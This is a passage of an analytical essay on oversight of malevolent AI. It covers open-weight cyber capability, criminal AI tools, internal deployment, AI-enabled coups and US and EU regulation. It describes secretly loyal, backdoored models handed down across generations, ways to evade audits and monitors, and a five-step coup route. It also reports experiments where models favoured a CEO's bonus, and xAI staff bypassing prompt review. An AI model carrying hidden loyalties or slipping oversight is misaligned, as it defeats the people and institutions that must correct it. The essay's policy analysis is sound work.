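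An exempt military still has rules. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, describes a US Defense Department directive that requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons, and NATO principles that bind suppliers through their contracts. These are mainly internal oversight, which might stop a rogue officer or a dishonest contractor but not a government whose policy is to build the system. In a democracy, courts and legislatures can intervene if someone tells them about it.

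The Act has another gap, which affects every builder. According to the European Commission, it does not cover research, development or prototyping until a system or model is released on the market. This exemption is reasonable for a law about products, because it keeps inspectors out of university laboratories. But it also covers the period in which a malevolent AI would be built, and the maker may never intend to sell it. The Act also imposes no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Ordinary criminal law still applies to all these people, but usually only once there is evidence of a crime.

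The best reply is that oversight doesn't always require the builder's obedience. A dishonest developer could evade a rule requiring it to submit its plans, but chip sellers could still enforce a rule about who may buy advanced chips in large numbers. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, data centres that draw as much electricity as a city, and many highly skilled people, all of which others can observe. Chip makers have sales records, electricity companies know their largest customers, and researchers change jobs and talk to one another.

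The cybercrime literature supports this reply for small groups. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, concludes that essentially nobody in the cybercrime underground has the resources or knowledge to develop a frontier language model. Criminals lack the research funding and organisation to do original work, and mostly adapt what industry and governments have invented. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also lists control over computing power among the more promising ways to keep advanced AI away from fanatics.

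The reply has limits, though. An observer can see a data centre without learning what its owner intends, because it looks the same whether its model will diagnose cancer or serve a dictator. States can also build their own data centres and order people not to talk about them. Most importantly, the reply applies only to builders who train a frontier model from scratch. Someone who steals a finished model, or downloads one its developer has released, needs far fewer chips and colleagues.

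### Secrecy and openness

Pistono and Yampolskiy worry particularly about secrecy. They argue that copyright, patents, trade secrets or an appeal to national security would shield a group that works with closed software and hardware. They add that closed software is less secure than open software and that intelligence agencies have tampered with closed products, sometimes without the makers' knowledge. They conclude that people should consider the existence of closed software unethical, although they think a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely.

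Parts of this argument don't concern malicious builders. Pistono and Yampolskiy cite Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle is useful for protecting a system against outsiders, but it has no bearing on whether the maker means well. Patents are also an odd example, because an inventor has to publish an invention to get one.

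The remaining argument for openness, that outsiders can't examine what they can't see, is sound. But openness reveals less about a modern AI model than about ordinary software. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers acquired in training, and nobody can read a builder's purpose from them as a programmer might from source code. Outsiders can still run and test the model, which has some value, but the argument better supports giving qualified inspectors access than giving everyone a copy.

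Pistono and Yampolskiy admitted that distributing open code widely might allow people without much technical skill to convert a safe AI into a malevolent one. They hoped that defenders would outnumber attackers, as they historically have in software, but noted that terrorists and criminals often find and exploit weaknesses, and said it was unclear how anyone could prevent this. They also welcomed the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, as a promising step, though OpenAI has since become one of the main developers of closed models.

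Dobrev (2018), in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, argued for restriction. He wrote that a child can't make a machine gun but can easily pull the trigger of one, and that the same goes for an AI somebody else has built. He wanted only vetted people to read papers describing the technology, as with the classified journals of the Soviet Union, and he raised the idea of licences for owning a computer. The machine-gun comparison fairly distinguishes building from using, but Dobrev's trust in the state is hard to share. He writes that he doesn't mind secret agents entering his computer because he knows they are responsible people, yet militaries and governments are the first two entries on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list. Secrecy would keep AI from the third and fourth groups by concentrating it in the first two.

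Developers have already released powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these are now only months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in mid-2026 for cyberattacks, where misuse is an immediate concern. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, which can take a human expert some 20 hours, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

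In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the AI research group Epoch AI, put open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Across capabilities in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May. In 2025, it had also found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier AI within a year.

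Whether such a lag is reassuring depends on what a malevolent AI would have to do. If it has to overpower defenders' best systems, a builder who is always months behind may never succeed. If some fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the lag only means that small groups reach that level months after the first frontier developer does. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. This seems right for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. The lag would be less reassuring for harms that nobody can repair in half a year.

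Open-weight and closed models differ more in their safeguards than in their capabilities. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, AISI points out, the developer permanently loses these options, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Those safeguards may be weak to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Price is no great obstacle either. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with $85 for the closed models.

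Open release has benefits, which AISI lists alongside the risks. Users can keep their data private and adapt a model to their needs, no company can change or withdraw the model they use, and some safety research requires direct access to the parameters. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubts that restrictions can still work. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries that it is no longer possible to confine powerful hacking capabilities to people with good intentions.

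Uren is probably right about the models that are already public, since nobody can recall them. But his argument doesn't settle what to do about future models. A review before release could still keep a more dangerous model from spreading, and reviewers would examine one identifiable developer instead of thousands of anonymous downloaders. That works only if the leading open-weight developers, several of them Chinese, also face effective review; otherwise, one that doesn't will release a similar model a few months later.

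### What criminals have managed so far

Cybercriminals are a useful test of what small groups can do with AI. They have a motive, they have been interested in AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many of them discuss their work on forums that researchers can read. A market now serves them. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described an "explosion" in the sale of AI crime tools on the dark web. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes one such service from its advertising, which is better evidence of demand than of what buyers get.

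Several of these products are ordinary models sold under another name. Kriminal.ai is marketed to criminals as a chatbot with no filters, but it resells access to Grok, the mainstream model from Elon Musk's xAI, according to research reported in Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. It isn't on the dark web, and anyone can find it through Google. In December 2026, two Russian outlets described buyers being defrauded in the same way. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) quotes experts who say that buyers of supposed hacking AI are overpaying for ordinary, safe models, and CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) gives the price of a normal subscription as $20 to $50.

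Some products are real. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos examined Luciferus, an uncensored AI service sold on a hacking forum, and found that it could generate malware. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* warns that the lack of guardrails lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime.

Hughes and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether that barrier has fallen. They collected 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, studied about 3,200 of them closely, and later added data up to July 2026. Uncensored "Dark AI" products attracted many requests for free access and much excited speculation, but the researchers saw no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with them. After leaving the market, the apparent developers of one famous product described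 it as nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT.

Beginners gained little from AI in general, because they could not recognise or correct its mistakes and already had ready-made criminal software that worked better. Skilled people saved some time on routine programming. The clearest changes were in spam websites, social media bots, romance scams and sexual harassment with fake images. From January 2026, many more forum members used Anthropic's Claude for programming, as people in legitimate companies did. But beginners still complained that it took expertise to get anything useful.

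Hughes and colleagues also found that safeguards on mainstream models work better than sceptics assume. By late 2024, ways around them had become hard to find and usually worked for only days or a week. Some criminals turned to open-weight models, but complained that these were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse results. Those drawbacks are less reassuring now that the best open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier, and the quality gap may continue to narrow.

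The study covers the public underground, not organised crime groups or intelligence services, which have more money and talk less. Successful users also have good reason to keep quiet. But the researchers argue that a method that worked would have produced guides, imitators and a market, as earlier criminal techniques did, and they found none of these for technical hacking. Security companies publish more alarming reports, but they have a commercial interest in doing so. The forum evidence therefore seems a better guide than those reports to what ordinary criminals can do, but it is a poor guide to what the most capable ones can do.

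Few of these products come close to the malevolent AI of the 2016 paper. Someone who resells access to Grok is enabling malicious use of a system that others built for ordinary purposes. A modified open-weight model for criminals does meet the definition, since its makers designed it to serve an illegitimate end, but nearly all its ability comes from the original developer's work. An earlier study that Hughes and colleagues cite found only eight underlying systems behind 212 criminal AI services. Because of this dependence, overseers can indirectly influence people they could never inspect, since rules for the companies that train and release models also limit what criminals can obtain. This indirect influence doesn't work against a malicious builder inside one of those companies.

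## Could people inside an AI company build one unnoticed?

The executives and staff of a frontier developer already have the best models, the chips to run them and the data to train new ones, which other builders would need to steal, buy or adapt. An overseer can hardly deny them these resources, so has to rely on their fear of getting caught, on detecting the project, or on colleagues who refuse to take part. The most developed argument that AI could weaken these obstacles is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy.

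Their subject is coups, which is narrower than malevolent AI in general. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a state illegally, including in an established democracy. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

### Three risk factors

Even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to carry out their policies. In AXRP's interview about the report, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains ordinary military coups with a thesis from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Officers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. This rarely works in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report describes three risk factors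 that could remove the need to persuade people.

One possibility is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey a single leader. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The resulting system will follow unethical orders as long as they are legal.

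Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to advance one person's or group's interests while appearing to work normally. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes this from bad goals that a system picks up by accident in training, which nobody gave it on purpose, and from published rules that tell a system to favour its maker, which are not hidden. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes possible cases ranging from a model that takes one fixed action in one narrow situation to a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal (the person it secretly serves).

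Researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, and an audit that examines only the model's answers can miss them, according to Kwon and colleagues. They also report that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. These are warning signs, but a demonstration in an open-weight model falls far short of a frontier system that pursues somebody's political plan for years.

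The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. When Forethought published the report, employees of AI companies could use models with few safeguards some months before the public got more restricted versions. Forethought expects companies to limit access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use. A few people would then have much better help with weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy than anyone trying to stop them.

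Of these, only a secretly loyal system is clearly a malevolent AI, since its makers design it for an illegitimate end. An obedient AI workforce may be an ordinary product until its owner gives it an illegitimate order, and exclusive access lets someone use a well-behaved system maliciously. But the risk factors reinforce one another, because an executive with obedient AI workers and exclusive access would be in the best position to build a secretly loyal system.

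### From one generation to the next

The report's route from a chief executive's office to a coup has five steps:

1. The chief executive replaces the people who develop AI with AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal.
3. Each generation gives the same loyalty to its successor.
4. Governments and armed forces adopt systems descended from these models without knowing about the loyalty.
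5. The systems seize power when the chief executive tells them to.

Armed forces would test AI systems before using them, but Forethought points out that the crucial time to prevent a secret loyalty may be long before the military buys anything. By the time it does, several generations of compromised systems might have helped develop the product.

The argument is persuasive mostly because of its first step. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model in 2025 would have needed skilled engineers to do a lot of technical work, and any of them could have refused, resigned or told somebody. The paper describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Once AI does the work, the executive needs to give the order only to machines.

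The more people have to know about a plan, the less likely it is to stay secret. If *k* people have to know and each has an independent chance *r* of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *r*)^*k*. With *r* at 5 per cent, a plan that needs 50 people has about an 8 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with about 77 per cent for one that needs five. These figures are only illustrative, and they probably understate the difference, because a plotter who needs only five accomplices can choose the five most loyal.

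This assumes that the AI workers won't refuse. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI models treat a boss's private interests. The researchers asked eight models, in 5,757 trials, whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was either just above or just below that target. Each model was told that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and was instructed to be objective.

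When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. This difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level, but the difference between the chief executive group and the other two groups combined was. In a follow-up with four of the models, the effect was larger when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor (12.2 points) than when it belonged to another executive (4.2 points).

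The effect is modest. Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts for the chief executive when the bonus was at stake, but those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. All eight were older or smaller than the best models of late 2026. Trimming a research budget is also a legal and debatable business decision, unlike planting a hidden loyalty. The experiment does suggest that some models favour a superior's interests without being asked, so a company can't assume that AI staff will object as readily as human staff would.

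### What happened at xAI

The best-known lapses of internal control over a chatbot's loyalties are much cruder than anything in the coup scenario. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the system prompt for Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's question. xAI later said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

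Newsday (2025) reported that Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received the same kind of answer. Because Grok kept making nearly identical points, she concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and that it was appearing far more often than intended.

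The replies stopped within hours, but xAI took nearly two days to explain them. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised more checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI also promised to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish the system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder (2025) confirmed that xAI published the prompts.

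xAI did not name the person responsible. Nor did it explain what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa on X, but that doesn't establish who ordered the change, and the public has only the company's own account.

It was also the second such incident in three months. In February 2025, users discovered that an instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. Any steps the company took afterward did not stop someone from bypassing review again in May.

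Neither version of Grok comes close to a malevolent AI that could help with a coup. Both changes were short written instructions, which a company can delete in minutes, and they did not alter the model's trained parameters. Grok had no long-term plan and did not hide what it was doing. The February instruction more closely resembles a secret loyalty, because it protected two named people and the company had not disclosed it. The May instruction was more conspicuous, but it promoted a political claim that did not obviously benefit any specific person.

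Still, the incidents show that on two occasions, someone inside a major AI company could change how a product treated political subjects without the approval that the company says it required. People outside the company detected the changes, partly by luck. If the May instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have assumed the answers were Grok's normal output.

### Harder to see than a public chatbot

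Users caught the changes at xAI because they were talking to Grok. In internal deployment, a company uses an AI system only within its own organisation, so no customers can notice odd answers, no reviewers can compare the model with its rivals, and sales don't drop if it misbehaves. The public may not know that the model exists.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) gives examples of how long AI companies have had systems internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and finished Voice Engine, a voice-generating system, more than a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These delays can have good reasons. The paper commends OpenAI's caution with Voice Engine because the company used the time for safety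 research.

A model in internal use may also have fewer safeguards than its public version. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also use "helpful-only" models, which comply with everything. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so a company has a reason to weaken them for its own staff. The company has less commercial reason to make an internal system safe, because customers never see that system's failures.

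Internal systems may need wide permissions too. A system that helps to train its successor needs computing power, access to the company's code and perhaps permission to change it. Stix and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, it could have permission to alter its own training or oversight, or those of its successors. Such a system would be far more useful than a public chatbot to somebody who wanted to pass on a secret loyalty. Stix and colleagues present much of this as plausible rather than proven because AI companies had published little about their internal systems, and that lack of information is also the problem they describe.

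To notice a malicious project, outsiders would need information about a company's internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes four categories of disclosure: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards they have, and how the company governs them. Its definition of an internally deployed model is broader than that of Stix and colleagues, covering any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use it. This seems sensible, since releasing a model to the public doesn't make its work inside the company more visible.

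Two of the proposed disclosures are especially relevant to a malicious insider. One is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, which indicates whether anybody would see a loyalty being added. The other is how many employees can use the internal models and how senior they are, which indicates whether access has narrowed to a few people at the top. Charnock and colleagues include human review among their four highest-priority disclosures, but not access. That ranking makes sense for accidents, but access seems at least as important when the threat is a malicious executive.

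They acknowledge that outsiders may find such reports hard to verify, but think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. This is reassuring about a company that wants to stay on good terms with regulators, but much less so about an executive planning to seize power, for whom one more false statement adds little risk. Independent access would be a better check. Charnock and colleagues mention a promising first step, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, examine their most capable internal models.

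### What has changed since 2025

Forethought said that all three risk factors depend on AI being much more advanced than it was in April 2025. It had in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and it thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. It also said that secretly building a loyalty into a prominent AI system in April 2025 would have been very difficult to do unnoticed.

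By late 2026, the automation of AI research had gone a long way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, assembled figures that the companies had published:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase that AI wrote | Over 90 per cent |
| Anthropic's AI research and development work that AI "leads" | 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February |
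| AI agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time | About 30,000 |
| AI agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 |
| AI agent activity that people review for safety | Under 0.01 per cent |

When AI "leads" a piece of work, agents do most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left to a human was choosing the direction of the research. The systems have also become much more capable. OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

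Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents with bad goals of their own, but their figures are also relevant to malicious executives. An executive no longer needs a large team of programmers to write the code for an AI project, and no human colleague looks at most of what the agents do, so *k* in the earlier formula has fallen.

Building an advanced AI still takes more than one person. Anthropic reports that its AI does not work fully autonomously in any part of AI research that it measures. People still set the broad direction and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. This authority rests with chief executives, chief scientists, senior safety officers and safety committees. Automation has started with the work of junior and mid-level staff, which leaves control with much the same people whom Davidson and his co-authors consider the greatest risk. A safety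 committee that can refuse approval is therefore a more important check than it was when hundreds of engineers also had to cooperate.

In the later steps of the scenario, a company's secretly loyal model would still have to spread into armed forces that had handed much of their fighting to machines. Figures about code at Anthropic are not evidence that this is happening. The conditions for creating a secret loyalty are therefore arriving sooner than the conditions for using one to take over a country. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI companies expect to fully automate AI research between 2027 and 2028.

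### Would nobody notice?

Davidson himself raises several doubts about the company route in the AXRP interview. He says a president planning a coup can openly demand obedient military AI and claim a legitimate reason. A chief executive has no such authority over the armed forces and would have to keep the AI's loyalty secret from many people for a long time.

Evidence might survive in training records or in stored copies of old models. Davidson imagines somebody inventing a better test five years later, running it on an old model and discovering the hidden loyalty. This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on several generations of models. If each generation has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the chance of getting through five generations without discovery is about 59 per cent, and through ten about 35 per cent. An executive might destroy the records, but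 an unexplained gap would be a reason to investigate.

Someone involved could also leak the plan. Davidson remarks that a company would fail at once if it told all its staff about a planned coup and asked them to keep quiet. A smaller group would be more likely to succeed, but it would probably have to include or deceive both the people who shape a model's behaviour and the people who test it.

Staff do sometimes object, and they may be punished for it. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports on a lawsuit against xAI. The engineer, Devin Kim, left the company in September 2025 after repeatedly complaining that it neglected safety, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026). His concerns included discrimination and the spread of information about weapons of mass destruction. A court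 has yet to rule on the allegations, which concern carelessness rather than malice. If they are true, they show that insiders notice problems and that a company can remove those who speak up.

Rival companies could provide another check. Davidson suggests that AI systems from two separate developers could examine each other for secret loyalties, and that armed forces could use both, so that one system could shut down a machine controlled by the other. A plotter would then have to compromise both companies. This depends on the companies staying fairly close in capability, because a much weaker model might miss a secret loyalty in a stronger one. Forethought expected the number of frontier projects to shrink as costs rose and AI began to speed up its own development. That had not happened by the end of 2026, at least among released models, where several companies were close in capability. Internal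 models could be further apart, and rivals can't examine them without access.

Military customers might also notice something. Davidson expects a future army to depend on hundreds of specialised AI systems in different machines rather than one general model. A secretly loyal model would have to help design many of these systems and keep them all open to its principal's control, while contractors reviewed the plans and the military looked for foreign spies. He doesn't know whether a model could do this, and considers the difficulty a real reason for hope.

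The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that an AI that can hide its loyalty from everybody else might also be hiding other goals from the executive. An executive who is 95 per cent sure of the system still faces a one in twenty chance of handing power to a machine, and the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life to lose. Davidson replies that a company willing to deploy a powerful model has already accepted much of this risk, and that its own tests could be better than those of outside auditors. He concedes that a plotter would want to spread the model faster than rivals spread theirs, and that a fear of hidden goals would discourage this. Filan's objection would probably matter to a cautious executive but do little to restrain a reckless one, because narcissistic or fanatical leaders tend not to doubt their own judgement.

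### How likely is it?

Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but calls the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent systems, that few effective checks will constrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want at least a little more power. Somebody would then have to decide to do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, and the plan would have to work. He considers each of these two steps less likely than not. Giving each a 40 per cent chance yields 16 per cent for both, and allowing for the other steps brings the total to roughly 10 per cent.

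This estimate includes coups by a president as well as by a company, so the risk from inside companies alone would be lower. Davidson wondered aloud whether the total should be higher, because a coup could happen by either route. The result also depends heavily on his guesses for the two uncertain steps. If each has a 20 per cent chance, their product is 4 per cent, and if each has a 60 per cent chance, it is 36 per cent. The rapid automation of AI research in 2026 is a reason to think such a plan is more likely to work, but it isn't evidence about how many executives would want to try.

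## How much oversight do AI developers face now?

The global board that Pistono and Yampolskiy had in mind still does not exist. But the European Union, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and six companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House. Developers therefore face some oversight as of December 2026, but it is thin. Whether it is too thin to hinder a malicious builder depends on what developers must show outsiders and whether anyone checks it.

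### What the laws require

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules for frontier AI that legislators in the EU and the United States enacted or proposed in 2025. It describes the laws as of January 2026, so later amendments, including New York's, may have changed some details.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. A Code of Practice explains how developers who sign it can comply. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, signatories write a high-level description of how they manage risk. They have to assess risks over a model's whole life, including its development, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. When they put a model on the market, they must also give regulators a detailed report on its capabilities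 and test results. However, they define their own risk tiers and decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, review it every year, and issue a report before releasing a new model. Their rules on internal use are also nearly identical. Both require a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from a company's internal use of its own models, which is a less common requirement.

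| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of general-purpose models, above all those with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers with a model in New York |
| What regulators receive | A risk management framework, plus a detailed report on each model put on the market | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The same summaries, plus a registration that developers renew every two years |
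| Deadline for reporting incidents | Set by the Code, at any stage of a model's life | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who verifies | Mostly the developer; regulators can request more documents | Nobody independent | Nobody independent |

In all three places, regulators depend mostly on what the developer writes. The two states ask for summaries but not the test data, methods or incident logs behind them. According to Kwon and Casper, neither law provides a way to check whether a summary is accurate.

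Employees can sometimes fill this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give monthly updates on the investigation. But its protections apply only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a secret loyalty while working on training data might not qualify. The RAISE Act, as Kwon and Casper describe it, has no such protections, which is a serious omission given how much depends on colleagues who object.

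A violation can be penalized only if someone discovers it. Kwon and Casper consider credible consequences necessary, but they point out that the same lack of information also hinders enforcement. In the inspection game, too, no fine deters a violation that inspections never catch. For a hidden project, the lack of independent verification therefore matters much more than the size of the fines in these laws.

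### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, such as the review of frontier models before release created by Executive Order 14409. In August 2026, five senators asked the Trump administration to explain how the review worked. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the oversight as unpredictable and the standards for judging a model's risk to national security as opaque. Unpredictable inspections can be useful because violators who don't know when inspectors will come have to be careful all the time. Unclear standards don't have this benefit, and they leave honest companies guessing about what would count as a problem.

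A larger agreement followed on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which some reports list as xAI and others as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control that the two-page document asks for:

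1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
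3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

In some ways this goes further than the state laws. It applies during training, when somebody would add a secret loyalty, and it brings in an outsider to check the controls. The committee could help protect against a malicious chief executive, because auditors could report to it directly. That depends on how independent the committee is, and a founder who controls most of a company's votes can usually replace its directors.

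But most of the oversight in the accord is internal. The only outsider is the auditor, which is hired by the company and reports to its board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". It also covers only six companies, which do not include Amazon or the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models.

The original document contained no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the companies, the White House published a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

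| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the existing deadlines is also slightly odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Hiring early could help if the auditor gets to comment on the standards, but it could also mean that the company chooses an auditor and then decides what the auditor will measure. None of the deadlines covers what the auditor may examine, although that largely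 determines whether an audit could find anything hidden.

### The argument over self-regulation

The administration presents the accord as a better way to get results than regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the document's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The document also allows that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as a continuation of the existing US policy of self-regulation.

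In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the framework as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Speed is probably the best argument for a voluntary deal. The deadline for hiring auditors is only 93 days after the signing, and few legislatures could write, pass and enforce an audit requirement in that time.

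The main criticism is that the companies decide what the commitments mean. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The standards due in January support this criticism, since they are the companies' internal ones. A coalition of advocacy groups had made a similar complaint about earlier voluntary commitments in a letter to the Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published two weeks before the signing. The groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and they called for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits.

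When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Even if this is true of everyone who signed the accord, it is a poor basis for oversight, because companies change leaders and a check on malicious insiders has to work when someone turns out to be untrustworthy. The accord itself is more prudent than Trump's defence of it, because it provides for two sets of auditors and a board committee and doesn't rely on good character alone.

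### The AI Safety Board bill

While the executives were at the White House, the Senate was considering a stricter measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked his colleagues to pass the bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

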